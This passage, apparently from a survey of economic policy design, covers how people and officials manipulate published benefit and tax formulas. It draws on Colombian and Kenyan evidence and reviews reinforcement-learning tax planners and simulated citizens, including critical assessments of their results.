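The same method can detect responses to a benefit rule. In the 1990s Colombia began scoring families from 0 (poorest) to 100 based on their answers to about two dozen questions on housing, utilities, education and family circumstances. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Municipal staff interviewed people at home and processed the answers themselves with software from the central government.

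*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) analysed the scores of about 18 million people in urban areas, collected between 1994 and 2003. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, the number of people dropped abruptly at scores just above 47, and the drop grew over the following years.

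Camacho and Conover checked whether something other than cheating could explain this. The country had a recession in 1999, but when they applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody stood to gain a benefit, the scores showed no break at 47. The formula itself did not mechanically produce a break. Better targeting of poor neighbourhoods does not explain it either, since municipalities kept surveying roughly the same mix of places.

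Camacho and Conover attribute much of the manipulation to local politicians seeking votes. About 415,000 people belonged to families whose answers were almost identical to those of other families interviewed in the same municipality and month. Of these people, 97 per cent scored below 47, compared with about half of those in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with some 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions. Neighbours copying from each other could hardly have produced so many identical records. The break at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in the six months before an election.

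Before officials knew the formula, many carried out extra interviews as elections approached, because residents thought an interview was enough to qualify. Releasing the formula to officials gave them a more effective method. Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of around 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. Some of those people may have been in need, in which case the formula had wrongly excluded them.

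Households adapt too. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, cites an experiment in Indonesia in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey. Colombia introduced a new formula in 2003 and kept it secret, but Camacho and Conover cite a study that found individuals manipulating it too.

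The Colombian records show that publishing a formula can change the data it uses, and roughly by how much. But they give a designer little help in choosing different questions or weights, because they don't show how easily people could alter each answer.

### An experiment with phone habits in Kenya

To choose weights that will still work once they are published, a designer has to measure how hard each behaviour is to change. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as lenders in Kenya do when deciding who can borrow. Each week the app randomly assigned each participant a payment rule. In some weeks the rule paid a flat sum, which showed people's ordinary habits. In other weeks it paid for a single behaviour, such as 12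 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call.

Some behaviours were far easier to change than others. The number of texts people sent was 49 times more responsive to payment than the number of people they called during the working day. People also responded less to deductions than to rewards.

In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use made them look like, say, a high earner. A standard statistical method had chosen one set of formulas by finding the few habits that best predicted each characteristic in the weeks without incentives. Björkegren and colleagues designed another set to allow for manipulation. For a formula that uses one behaviour, their model assumes that a person whose ordinary level is $x_i$ will move to

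$$x_i^{*} = x_i + \frac{\beta}{c_i}$$

where $\beta$ is the payment per action and $c_i$ measures how quickly it becomes costly for that person to change. If $y_i$ is what the person ought to receive, the standard method picks $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimise the average of $(y_i - \alpha - \beta x_i)^2$. The robust method minimises the average of

$$\left(y_i - \alpha - \beta\left(x_i + \frac{\beta}{c_i}\right)\right)^2$$

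This is the same step as replacing income with $1-t$ before choosing a tax rate. If $c_i$ were the same for everyone, gaming would raise every score by the same amount and the designer could subtract it through $\alpha$, but this adjustment can't correct for differences between people. In the model, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could game twice as easily as someone at the 10th. When Björkegren and colleagues left out the unexplained part of these differences, the model predicted a formula's errors no better than assuming that nobody would change their behaviour.

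High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts, so the standard income formula paid 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. Because people can easily change how many texts they send, the robust formula cut that deduction to 0.11 cents but kept most of the payment for calls. Some participants saw the formula and a calculator, while others learned only which characteristic the app was trying to guess. Across all the characteristics, the typical gap between what people received and what they should have received was as follows.

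| Formula | Hidden from participants | Shown to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust to manipulation | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard formula increased its error by 23 per cent. Publishing the robust formula instead would give an error only 9.3 per cent higher than keeping the standard formula hidden.

These errors are about as large as the average payment, because phone habits predicted income and intelligence only weakly. The income formula on its own showed no statistically significant improvement. The experiment is good evidence that anticipating manipulation helps, but the formulas were too inaccurate to use in a real benefit program. The model predicted the direction of the effect better than its size. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard formula once published, far above the actual $4.64.

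Participants who did not see the formula often changed their behavior in the wrong direction, for example by making fewer calls when trying to look rich. This supports Lucas's argument for openness.

Few governments could run 16 weeks of randomised payments before designing each rule. In their 2026 online appendix, Björkegren and colleagues tested a cheaper substitute, which was to ask people to guess how Kenyans would respond. The guesses implied that an extra text was about a hundred times more costly than the experiment found. A formula based on them still recovered most of the predicted improvement for income, but none for intelligence. The appendix also adapts the method to cases where a rule is already in force and behaviour without it can no longer be observed. This version still requires some random variation in the rule, and its results depend more on the model being right.

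### Why the estimates travel badly

A bunching estimate describes people near one threshold who are choosing between slightly different incomes. It misses anyone who emigrated or stopped working because of the tax, and it gives little guidance on how people far from the threshold would behave. A planner may nonetheless try tax schedules that nobody in the data has faced. The Kenyan estimates likewise cover only the behaviours that the researchers paid people to change.

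Responses also take time. Kleven and Waseem found that people who had filed tax returns before were less likely to be in the range that should have been empty, which suggests that taxpayers learn. Records from a rule's first years therefore tend to understate the eventual response, unless the early response was mostly a change in timing, as when British high earners brought income forward.

Small reforms can mislead for a related reason. In the example from the previous section, the citizen earns 0.75 at a tax rate of 0.25. If the rate rises to 0.30, the best response is to earn 0.70, but a citizen who still earns 0.75 loses only about half of one per cent of the attainable payoff. Avoiding the trouble of reading the tax notice might be worth that much. If the rate rises to 0.50, a citizen who ignores the change loses 25 per cent. An analyst who saw no response to the small rise might conclude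 that the elasticity was zero, when in the example it is 1. Raj Chetty's *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions* uses this reasoning to calculate which elasticities are consistent with an observed response, given how large a loss people will tolerate before they adjust. The elasticity is much more uncertain for hours worked than for whether people work at all.

Most tax estimates also combine real changes with relabelling. Kleven and Waseem partly separated the two by comparing clusters in taxable income with clusters in wages, which employers report independently. They concluded that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real. They also found clear relabelling at another notch, where Pakistan taxed people more heavily if over half their income came from self-employment. An unusually large number of taxpayers reported a share just below half.

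The proportions depend on what the government taxes. Pakistani companies paid tax on either profits or turnover, whichever bill was larger, and profits are easier to hide. *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity* (Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2015) used the point where firms switched between the two to estimate that taxing turnover reduced evasion by up to 60 to 70 per cent of corporate income. An elasticity measured under the profit tax would have been a poor predictor of how firms respond to a turnover tax.

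### Giving the simulator a range

The estimates are too uncertain for the planner to rely on a single elasticity. A simple case shows how much revenue is lost by choosing the wrong one. Suppose each citizen earns $(1-t)^e$, where $t$ is the tax rate and $e$ is the elasticity, and the government wants only revenue. The best rate is then $1/(1+e)$. The table uses the two ends of Browne and Phillips's range, 0.31 and 0.95, and one value in between, and gives the revenue from each rate as a percentage of the most the government could have raised.

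| Planner's assumption and chosen rate | True elasticity 0.31 | True elasticity 0.60 | True elasticity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31, rate 76% | 100 | 93 | 75 |
| 0.60, rate 63% | 94 | 100 | 95 |
| 0.95, rate 51% | 84 | 96 | 100 |

A planner trained only on citizens with an elasticity of 0.31 would lose a quarter of the possible revenue if the true elasticity were 0.95. The middle rate loses at most about 6 per cent. To find a rate like that by trial and error, the planner has to train on citizens with different elasticities, which the programmer can arrange by drawing a new value from the range at the start of each episode.

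The programmer should treat uncertainty about the average response separately from differences between people. The simulated average should vary from one episode to the next, because there is one true average but nobody knows it. Each episode should also include people who respond differently, because every real population contains both people who study the rules closely and people who never read them. Giving everyone the average response would remove these differences, which did most of the damage in Kenya.

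The simulator also needs ranges for how quickly people respond and how much of the response is relabelling. These values should not vary independently, because a given cluster of taxpayers could reflect a high elasticity with many people failing to adjust, or a low elasticity with few, but not every combination. One way to find plausible combinations is to run the simulator on the existing tax schedule and keep only the combinations that reproduce the clusters in real tax records.

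Even a good elasticity estimate may not be the best value to optimise with. In Zheng and colleagues' simulated economy, the Saez tax performed best with a different elasticity from the one estimated from the workers' behaviour. Using a range of elasticities also cannot make up for leaving a participant out of the simulator. No set of household elasticities would have predicted what Colombian officials did with the poverty score, so a simulator for that kind of rule needs to include the people who administer it.

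## Training the planner and the simulated citizens together

A programmer can build responses to tax into a simulator by giving each simulated citizen an elasticity. In two-level reinforcement learning, the programmer instead gives the citizens a goal and a list of possible actions, and they learn by trial and error how to respond to the taxes they face. Meanwhile, the planner learns which taxes lead to good outcomes, given those responses. Zheng and colleagues started this line of work with the AI Economist, developed between 2020 and 2022, and later tax simulators have built on it or used it as a baseline.

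### An economy of wood, stone and houses

The AI Economist's main test world, Gather-Trade-Build, is a grid of 25 by 25 squares for four workers, or 40 by 40 for ten. Wood and stone appear at random on certain squares, and workers collect them by moving there. A worker can use one unit of each to build a house, which pays between 10 and 30 coins depending on the worker's building skill. Workers can also buy and sell wood and stone in an auction, at prices from 0 to 10 coins. Moving, gathering, trading and building all require labour.

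At each step a worker picks one of 50 actions: four moves, 44 different bids and offers, building a house, or doing nothing. Workers see the squares around them, their own goods and skill, market prices, the current tax rates and an anonymous list of last year's incomes. Each worker tries to maximise

$$u_i = \frac{C_i^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - L_i$$

where $C_i$ is the worker's coins, $L_i$ is the labour they have done so far, and $\eta$ sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. Nobody programmed the workers to specialise, but they did. Those with little building skill learned to gather materials and sell them, and the most skilled learned to buy materials and build.

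Each episode has 1,000 steps, divided into ten equal tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, either keeping last year's rate or choosing a multiple of 5 per cent from 0 to 100. It observes the market, what each worker owns and what each earned the year before, but not their skills. A real tax authority similarly can't observe how much more a surgeon could earn by working harder. At the end of the year, the simulator collects the tax and shares it equally among the workers.

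### Two measures of social welfare

Zheng and colleagues gave their planners one of two objectives. One is a weighted average of the workers' utilities, with more weight on the poor:

$$W = \sum_i \omega_i u_i, \qquad \omega_i \propto \frac{1}{C_i}$$

The weights add up to 1, so if two workers hold 10 and 30 coins, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The other objective multiplies equality by productivity:

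$$W = \left(1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{gini}\right) \times \sum_i C_i, \qquad \text{gini} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |C_i - C_j|}{2N\sum_i C_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of workers. The bracket, which measures equality, is 1 when everyone has the same number of coins and 0 when one worker has them all.

In the weighted average, the weights change whenever the workers' coins do. Suppose the worker with 30 coins gets another 30 and nothing else changes. If $\eta$ is close to 1 and nobody has done any labour, measured welfare falls slightly, from 2.58 to 2.56, even though the richer worker is better off. This happens because the average now gives more weight to the poorer worker.

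With a little algebra, equality times productivity becomes

$$W = \frac{2}{N-1}\sum_{i<j}\min(C_i, C_j)$$

so in every pair of workers only the poorer one's coins count. With four workers, an extra coin adds 2 to the score if it goes to the poorest, 4/3 or 2/3 if it goes to one of the middle two, and nothing if it goes to the richest. Effort doesn't appear at all. A tax schedule that drove everyone to exhaustion for a few more coins each would score better than one that let them rest.

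### The training loop

Each round of training runs 30 copies of the economy in parallel for 200 steps. At every step, a neural network takes a worker's observations and outputs a probability for each action, and the program samples one. The workers share this network but behave differently because they observe different things, including their own skill. A separate network sets the tax rates at the start of each tax year. The simulator then carries out the actions and rewards each worker by the change in that worker's utility and the planner by the change in social welfare.

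At the end of the round, the program has 6,000 samples of experience for the planner and 6,000 for each worker. It uses them to adjust the weights $\theta$ of each network in roughly this direction:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t; \theta)\right]$$

where $o_t$ is what the worker or planner observed. The effect is to make an action more likely if high rewards tended to come with it. Zheng and colleagues used a version called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a policy can move in one update. They made 40 updates to the workers' network in each round and four to the planner's. The next round starts with the new networks.

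This loop is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. When the planner changes the rates, some work may no longer pay enough to be worth doing, and once the workers change their behaviour, a schedule that used to score well may score badly. Early in training, both sides also act largely at random, so each adapts to the other's mistakes.

The workers can also stop working. An untrained worker wanders about, loses reward for its labour and rarely finishes a house, so it gets a higher reward by doing nothing. High taxes make this worse by taking most of the coins when it does build one. If all the workers stop, no tax schedule raises any revenue and the planner has nothing to learn from.

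Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by introducing the difficulties gradually. For the first 50 million steps the workers trained without taxes, while the cost of labour rose slowly to its full level. Taxes then came in for another billion steps, with a cap on the rates that started low and rose. At first the planner's rates were also close to random. The program kept them that way by adding a bonus for *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable a policy is:

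$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a \mid o)\right]$$

As this bonus shrank, the planner could favour the rates that scored well, and it began to do so strongly after about 30 million steps.

The random taxes give the workers practice with rates that no sensible planner would choose. Workers who had only faced rates near 20 per cent would react arbitrarily to 70 per cent, and the planner would misjudge the effect of that rate when it tried it. In a 2021 version of the work, Zheng and colleagues explain that this training has to come first because it brings the workers close to the best responses that the leader-follower problem requires. The workers' network also takes the tax rates as an input, so the planner learns from behaviour that changes with the rate, as a leader needs to.

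The gradual start seems to be necessary. When Zheng and colleagues reduced the entropy bonus too quickly, the planner failed to improve. Even on their final schedule, welfare fell as the taxes were introduced and fluctuated widely before it rose. Rawat describes a similar problem in the simulated economy with 100 worker-consumers, 10 firms and a government, where the learners never got beyond trivial behaviour without staged training.

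### A test with a known answer

Before relying on the loop in a complicated world, Zheng and colleagues tried it in one where economists already know the best tax. In this one-step economy, the planner sets the rates once and 100 workers each choose how many hours $l$ to work at a personal hourly wage $\nu$. Each worker's utility is take-home pay minus $c\,l^{\delta}$, where $c$ and $\delta$ are fixed numbers. At a marginal tax rate $\tau$, and ignoring the hundredth of their own tax that comes back to them, workers do best by choosing hours so that

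$$(1-\tau)\,\nu = c\,\delta\, l^{\delta-1}$$

Income is then proportional to $(1-\tau)^{1/(\delta-1)}$, so everyone's elasticity is $1/(\delta-1)$. If $\delta$ were 3, for example, the elasticity would be 0.5. The workers do not trade, so nobody's choice affects anyone else's.

These are the conditions that the Saez formula assumes. In full, it sets the marginal rate at income $z$ to

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1 - G(z)}{1 - G(z) + \alpha(z)\,e}$$

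where $G(z)$ is the average weight that the objective gives to people earning more than $z$, $\alpha(z)$ compares how many people earn about $z$ with how many earn more, and $e$ is the elasticity. If $G$ is zero, because the government cares only about the revenue it gets from high earners, this becomes the revenue formula used for Britain's top rate.

The learned schedule closely matched the Saez tax, and the small difference in welfare was not statistically significant. Having no tax, or a version of the 2018 US federal income tax, did much worse. This is good evidence that the training loop can find the best tax when there is a known answer to check against. The test needs few resources, and I think anyone building such a planner should run it first. The result does not show that the loop finds the best tax once workers trade and plan ahead, because nobody knows what that tax is.

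### What the planner gained

In Gather-Trade-Build with four workers, the learned taxes beat the Saez tax by 8 per cent on inverse-income-weighted utility and by 12 per cent on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2 per cent and 8.6 per cent. Zheng and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, and the differences were statistically significant. They also searched for the elasticity at which the Saez tax performed best, so the baseline was not artificially weak.

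The percentage gains in utility are hard to interpret because utility has no natural zero. Adding the same constant to everyone's utility would leave the best tax unchanged but could turn a gain of 8 per cent into one of 4 or 16. Equality times productivity does have a natural zero, so the 12 per cent gain over the Saez tax on that objective is meaningful. But the US federal schedule often scored higher than the Saez tax on that objective, especially with ten workers, so the gain over the best baseline was smaller than the gain over Saez.

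With four workers, the learned schedule had an unusual shape. Marginal rates were highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the ranges just below (9 to 39) and just above (160 to 510). The US schedule rises with income. The Saez tax falls in this simulation because Zheng and colleagues capped workers' building skill and there are few very high earners.

Trade helps to explain the low rates on high incomes. When the rate between 204 and 510 coins goes up, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone. Prices drop, and the gatherers who sell those materials earn less, even though their incomes are far below 204 coins. The Saez formula misses this effect because it assumes that one person's response to tax doesn't change other people's incomes. Under the learned taxes, the least skilled workers earned 9 per cent more from trading than under the baselines, and transfers from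 the most skilled worker to the others were 46 per cent larger. Both increases occurred even though the workers had learned to shift income between years to reduce their tax.

Zheng and colleagues could not explain every feature of the schedules, which changed with the map, the objective and the number of workers. When they repeated the training in the same setting with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices), the schedules were similar. The median distance between two schedules was 0.15 when they came from the same setting and 0.57 when they came from different settings. If the difference were equal across all seven brackets, the tax rates in each bracket would differ by about 6 percentage points in the same setting and about 22 in different settings.

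This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but it does not rule out other equilibria, because every run began with workers who had trained without taxes.

### From ten workers to ten thousand households

A grid with four or ten workers is far simpler than a national economy. *TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a larger simulator built around a standard economic model in which households differ in wealth and productivity and save to protect themselves against bad years. In each step, which represents a year, a household chooses how many hours to work and what share of its resources to save. It can't borrow. A single firm produces everything, a bank turns savings into capital, and the government taxes income, wealth and consumption. Households' starting wealth comes from a 2022 survey of American families.

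The planner's rule in TaxAI is simpler than a set of brackets. A household with income $i$ keeps

$$\frac{1-\tau}{1-\xi}\; i^{\,1-\xi}$$

after income tax, where $\tau$ sets the general level of the tax and $\xi$ sets how steeply it rises. Two similar numbers fix the wealth tax, and a fifth fixes government spending as a share of output. To keep the planner's input small, Mi and colleagues let it see only the wage and some averages for the richest 10 per cent and the poorest 50 per cent of households.

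The TaxAI paper compared seven learning methods with having no tax and with a genetic algorithm, an older search method that keeps and recombines the best candidates. All seven learning methods produced results with 1,000 households, but only two did with 10,000. These were independent PPO, in which each learner treats the others as part of its environment, and MADDPG, in which learners share information during training. Speed is also an obstacle. On a single processor thread, the simulator ran about 480 steps a second with 100 households and about four with 10,000. At four steps a second, the billion steps that the AI Economist used would take nearly eight years.

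The choice of objective also had a large effect on inequality. When MADDPG trained the planner with 100 households and rewarded it only for economic growth, the richest tenth consumed about 190 times as much as the poorest half. The poor worked about twice as much as the rich, and their average utility was −25.6 a year, compared with 8.7 for the rich.

### A population in place of individuals

As the number of households grows, tracking what each one does becomes impractical for the learning algorithm. In their later work on Stackelberg mean-field games, Mi and colleagues replace the individuals with a distribution, which records what share of the population is in each situation and takes each action. (The term "mean field" comes from physics, where the same method is used for large numbers of particles.) A household then responds to the government and to this distribution, rather than to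 each of the other 999 households.

In the algorithm, each learner has a network that estimates how much total reward a situation will lead to. For the government, a full version would need the states and actions of all $N$ households as inputs. Mi and colleagues approximate it by an average of simpler terms, each of which involves the government and one household:

$$Q(s, a, \text{all households}) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde{Q}(s, a, s_j, a_j)$$

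where $s$ and $a$ are the government's state and action and $s_j$ and $a_j$ are those of household $j$. This network does not grow with the population, and training took about 14 hours with 1,000 households.

The other part of the method follows the order of a leader-follower game. The program holds the government's policy fixed and trains the households for several updates, so they move towards their best response. It then updates the government's policy against those households and repeats the cycle.

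Under this approximation, all households share one policy, so two households in the same position who face the same tax will do the same thing. Real people in the same situation behave differently, and in the Kenyan phone experiment these unexplained differences made the published formulas inaccurate.

### Ten trillion per head

Mi and colleagues tested the mean-field method in TaxAI, with economic growth as the government's objective. Rawat reports a fourfold gain in GDP per head over the Saez tax and a nineteenfold gain over the US federal tax. The original figures, which are in the simulator's units of money, are stranger than these ratios suggest. Each run lasts at most 300 simulated years.

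| Tax policy | GDP per head, 100 households | Years, 100 households | GDP per head, 1,000 households | Years, 1,000 households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 137,000 | 1.1 | 141,000 | 1.0 |
| US federal tax | 488 billion | 289.6 | 141,000 | 1.0 |
| Saez tax | 2.34 trillion | 300 | 635 billion | 100.6 |
| Mean-field method | 9.59 trillion | 300 | 11.0 trillion | 300 |

GDP per head under the learned policy is 70 million times what it is without taxes. Under the same US tax, GDP per head is 488 billion with 100 households but only 141,000 with 1,000. A change in population size would not have such a large effect in a real economy.

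Much of this comes from how long each run lasted, as shown in the columns for years. TaxAI ends a run early if inequality passes a limit, if output can't cover consumption and government spending, if a household goes bankrupt, or if a number gets too large for the computer. An economy stopped in its first year has no time to grow, while one that avoids these conditions can keep growing for 300 years. Going from 137,000 to 9.59 trillion in that time requires growth of about 6 per cent a year. The fourfold gain over the Saez tax amounts to roughly half a percentage point of extra growth a year over the same period.

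Even 6 per cent growth is hard to reconcile with the model. In the equations Mi and colleagues published for TaxAI, output is $K^{1/3}L^{2/3}$, where $K$ is capital and $L$ is labour, and technology never improves. Labour can't grow much, because hours have a ceiling and productivity tends to return to its average. To raise output 70-million-fold through capital alone, the economy would need more than $10^{23}$ times as much capital. Replacing the 6 per cent of capital that wears out each year would then take far more than the economy's entire output.

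In the original TaxAI experiments, a 100-household economy that lasted the full 300 years reached a GDP of only about 17 million per head, less than 1/500,000 of 9.59 trillion. Either the simulator or its settings must have changed between the two papers, or the code does something that the published equations do not describe. I would not use these GDP figures as evidence about any real tax.

The comparison also depends strongly on how the households start out. Mi and colleagues tested a version of their method without the leader-follower cycle or the mean-field approximation. With 100 untrained households, its economy ended after one year, at 121,000 per head. When the households began by imitating the survey data, the same version lasted 300 years and reached 7.4 trillion, compared with 10.1 trillion for the full method, and its social welfare was slightly higher. Most of the gap with untrained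 households therefore came from their failure to get through the first year.

The Saez tax was also at a disadvantage because Mi and colleagues used an elasticity of about 1 from a regression, without searching for the value that worked best as Zheng and colleagues had done. The results still support a more modest conclusion, that in this simulator the full method reliably keeps the economy within the programmers' limits, with either 100 or 1,000 households and without any head start from the survey.

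### Governments that compete

A country that taxes capital heavily may see it leave for another country, which a simulator with a single government cannot represent. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, put several governments, each with its own households, into one simulation. Each government tries to maximise a score that combines output with equality. Capital flows between them according to

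$$\text{capital gained by group } n = -\phi\,(\tau_n - \bar{\tau})\,K_n$$

where $\tau_n$ is the group's capital tax rate, $\bar{\tau}$ is the average rate, $K_n$ is the group's capital and $\phi$ sets how easily capital moves. When $\phi$ is 1, a government that taxes capital 5 points above the average loses 5 per cent of its capital that year.

Their training method takes two ideas from the AI Economist. First, households act every year, but each government keeps its policy for ten years, which gives its households time to respond before it sets policy again. Second, the training introduces competition gradually by raising $\phi$ from 0 to 1 over 1,000 episodes, so each government first learns to deal with its own households and later with its rivals.

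With two governments, the new method's average GDP was 4.1 per cent higher than under independent PPO, and its Gini coefficients for income and wealth were 5.0 and 4.9 per cent lower. Household consumption was 4.8 per cent lower. The two other learning methods reached a GDP within the margin of error of the new method's, but with more inequality and less than half the household consumption. With five governments, the new method had the lowest inequality and the highest consumption of the four, and all its runs lasted 300 years, but it also had the lowest GDP, at 5.21 million compared with 5.64 million for the highest.

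### What "converged" means

Researchers usually say that training has converged when further training no longer changes the result, either because rewards have leveled off or because successive policies are nearly identical. Rawat describes one method for macroeconomic models that stops training once two successive policies differ by less than a set tolerance.

A training curve can flatten even when training has gone badly. The workers may all have stopped working, the planner may have lost the randomness it needed to discover a better policy, or the updates may have become too small to matter. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong. Repeating the training with different random seeds, as Zheng and colleagues did, rules out an unlucky seed but not a problem that occurs in every run.

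It is more informative to ask whether anyone could still do better. *Exploitability* is the amount a participant could gain by switching to a best response while everyone else carries on as before:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{b_i'} u_i(b_i', b_{-i}, \rho) - u_i(b_i, b_{-i}, \rho)$$

Here $b_i$ is what the citizen does now, $b_i'$ is any alternative, $b_{-i}$ is what the others do and $\rho$ is the rule. At an equilibrium, exploitability is zero for everyone. To estimate it, a researcher trains one participant from scratch while keeping all the other policies fixed, and measures how much that participant's reward rises.

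Mi and colleagues report this figure for their mean-field method as the sum of the government's possible gain and a household's. It was 0.002 with 100 households and 0.023 with 1,000. Without the leader-follower cycle, it was 3.161 and 1.213 respectively. This is better evidence for the method than the GDP figures, because it tests whether households responded sensibly to the tax they faced.

An exploitability test would also be useful for the competing governments. In Guo and colleagues' equations, the capital tax drives capital away but raises no revenue. Unless extra capital made a group much less equal, each government would do best to set the tax as low as it could. The incentive to undercut also grows with the number of rivals, because each government then has less influence on the average. Yet the learned capital tax averaged about 17 per cent of its allowed range with two governments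 and 23 per cent with five. It seems to me that training stopped before reaching an equilibrium. The test could settle this by holding the other governments' policies fixed and letting one government cut its tax.

Estimates of exploitability are lower bounds, because a more thorough search for a better response can find a bigger gain but never a smaller one. An estimate near zero may just mean that the search was weak. Rawat mistakenly calls such estimates upper bounds. In small enough problems, a computer can find the exact best response, which makes the figure reliable. Rawat did this in a simple game with a large population. With one training method, average exploitability was 1,316, 60 or 797, depending only on the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

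Low exploitability also doesn't mean that the outcome is good. In the example with one citizen, suppose the government charges a rate of 1/3 and the citizen earns 2/3. Neither can gain by changing course alone, so exploitability is zero. Both would be better off at a rate of 0.25, where the citizen earns 0.75, and a government able to commit should choose that rate. But exploitability is higher there, because the government could gain about 0.016 by breaking its promise. To judge a planner that is supposed to lead, a researcher has to let the citizens respond again after each change the planner tries.

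Small amounts of exploitability can also matter. In the same example, a citizen who ignores a rise in the rate from 0.25 to 0.30 loses almost nothing, but the government collects 7 per cent more revenue than it would if the citizen responded fully. A planner might learn policies that depend on this extra revenue.

Finally, the search covers only actions that exist in the simulator. A worker in Gather-Trade-Build can't hide coins from the planner, so even zero exploitability wouldn't show whether people could gain by evading taxes.

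## Simulating citizens with human data and language models

Simulated citizens who learn to maximise a payoff can be no more realistic than the payoff and actions they are given. Some researchers therefore try to add more evidence about real people. They write rules that people seem to follow, build learners whose mistakes persist, train models to copy recorded choices, or give a language model a person's biography and ask what that person would do.

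Each method can reproduce much of how people behave under existing rules. But a planner searches among rules that nobody has faced yet, so it needs simulated citizens who respond to a new rule as real people would. Most published studies do not test whether simulated citizens respond this way.

### Hand-written rules and imperfect learners

A hand-written rule is the simplest option. A programmer might have every household spend 90 per cent of its take-home pay, or earn $n(1-t)^e$ at tax rate $t$, as in the bunching model. Anyone can read and dispute such a rule. It suits nearly mechanical behaviour, such as payroll software withholding tax, and small reforms where analysts have measured the elasticity well. It assumes that people respond only in the ways the programmer wrote down. Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, call this a "knowledge bottleneck", because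 modellers must work out in advance what will matter to people.

Payoff-maximising learners find their own responses to a rule, but they usually train until they respond almost perfectly, whereas real people may face a rule only once or twice in their lives. Economists also use reinforcement learning to describe people with such limited experience, and Rawat discusses it as a model of bounded rationality.

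In Kaplowitz (2025), *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, simulated households decide each quarter how much of their money to spend. They cannot calculate what their savings will be worth to them later, so they keep an estimate $V_\theta(x)$ of the value of having $x$ dollars and correct it as they go. In simplified form, the correction is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \lambda_t\,\big[\,u(c) + \beta V_\theta(x') - V_\theta(x)\,\big]\,\nabla_\theta V_\theta(x)$$

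where $u(c)$ is the satisfaction from this quarter's spending, $x'$ is the money available next quarter and $\beta$ discounts the future. The bracket measures how much better or worse things turned out than the household expected. The learning rate $\lambda_t$ shrinks slowly as the household gains experience. Every household starts with the correct estimate, so any later error comes from what has happened to it.

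Kaplowitz wanted to explain two findings about Americans. In the 2020 recession, unemployed people who had previously had little savings spent 53 cents of each extra dollar of benefits, while those who had had more spent 29 cents, although neither group was short of cash at the time. Other research found that people who have been unemployed more in the past spend less than others with the same current income and wealth. The simulated households in these two savings groups spent 50 and 34 cents respectively, and past unemployment also lowered their average spending. Kaplowitz argues that simple pessimism about losing one's job cannot explain both findings, because it would reduce both people's overall spending and the share of each extra dollar they spend.

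If this is right, the same benefit can have different effects on two households with identical records. A simulator that trains everyone to a best response would remove this difference. Imperfect learners therefore seem a good choice for simulating rules that people rarely encounter, such as unemployment benefits. However, the designer has to decide how people learn and how fast. Kaplowitz also built the model with these two findings in mind, so the fact that it matches them is weak evidence that it would predict the response to a new benefit.

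### Models that copy recorded choices

An imitation model learns from records of people's circumstances and choices to predict what someone in given circumstances will choose. One example is Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on data from psychology experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants and whole experiments excluded from its training data, and that they concluded it could predict behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language".

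Imitation assumes that people who look alike in the records will keep making similar choices under the new rule. This is reasonable when the records cover many versions of a rule, for example because hundreds of towns have set different rates. If the records cover only one version, a model can't learn from them how people respond when the rule changes.

In the earlier example with one taxpayer, if the rate has always been 0.25, every recorded income is 0.75. A model that always predicts 0.75 fits the records perfectly, but a planner that relied on it would set the rate too high, as did the planner that ignored the taxpayer's response. Adding more records from the same years would not correct this error.

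The largest project of this kind is *S2-MAS*, from the University of Hong Kong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used survey data to create 500 million synthetic households, each with 36 characteristics such as age, income and debt. They also trained a small model to predict financial choices, using 2.93 million examples from surveys, and tested it on 240,458 answers from other respondents. It got 74.6 per cent right, compared with 71.8 per cent for always guessing the most common answer to each question. The model's advantage was larger on a score that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones (38.4 against 32.2).

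The other 13 models in the full test, including several much larger general-purpose ones, got fewer answers right than guessing the most common answer would have. So training on human choices helps. The respondent's profile also helps, since the trained model's accuracy fell from 74.4 to 69.6 per cent when Li and colleagues gave it someone else's profile.

They then drew 12 million of the synthetic households and simulated whether each would put off a large purchase or borrow for it. Each household chose once with a purchase and credit limit of 20,000 yuan and once with 30,000. The higher figure raised average spending over the year by 2,887 yuan. All 2.36 million households headed by someone aged 65 or over put off the purchase both times. Li and colleagues say this age pattern needs checking against real demand before anyone uses it in a forecast.

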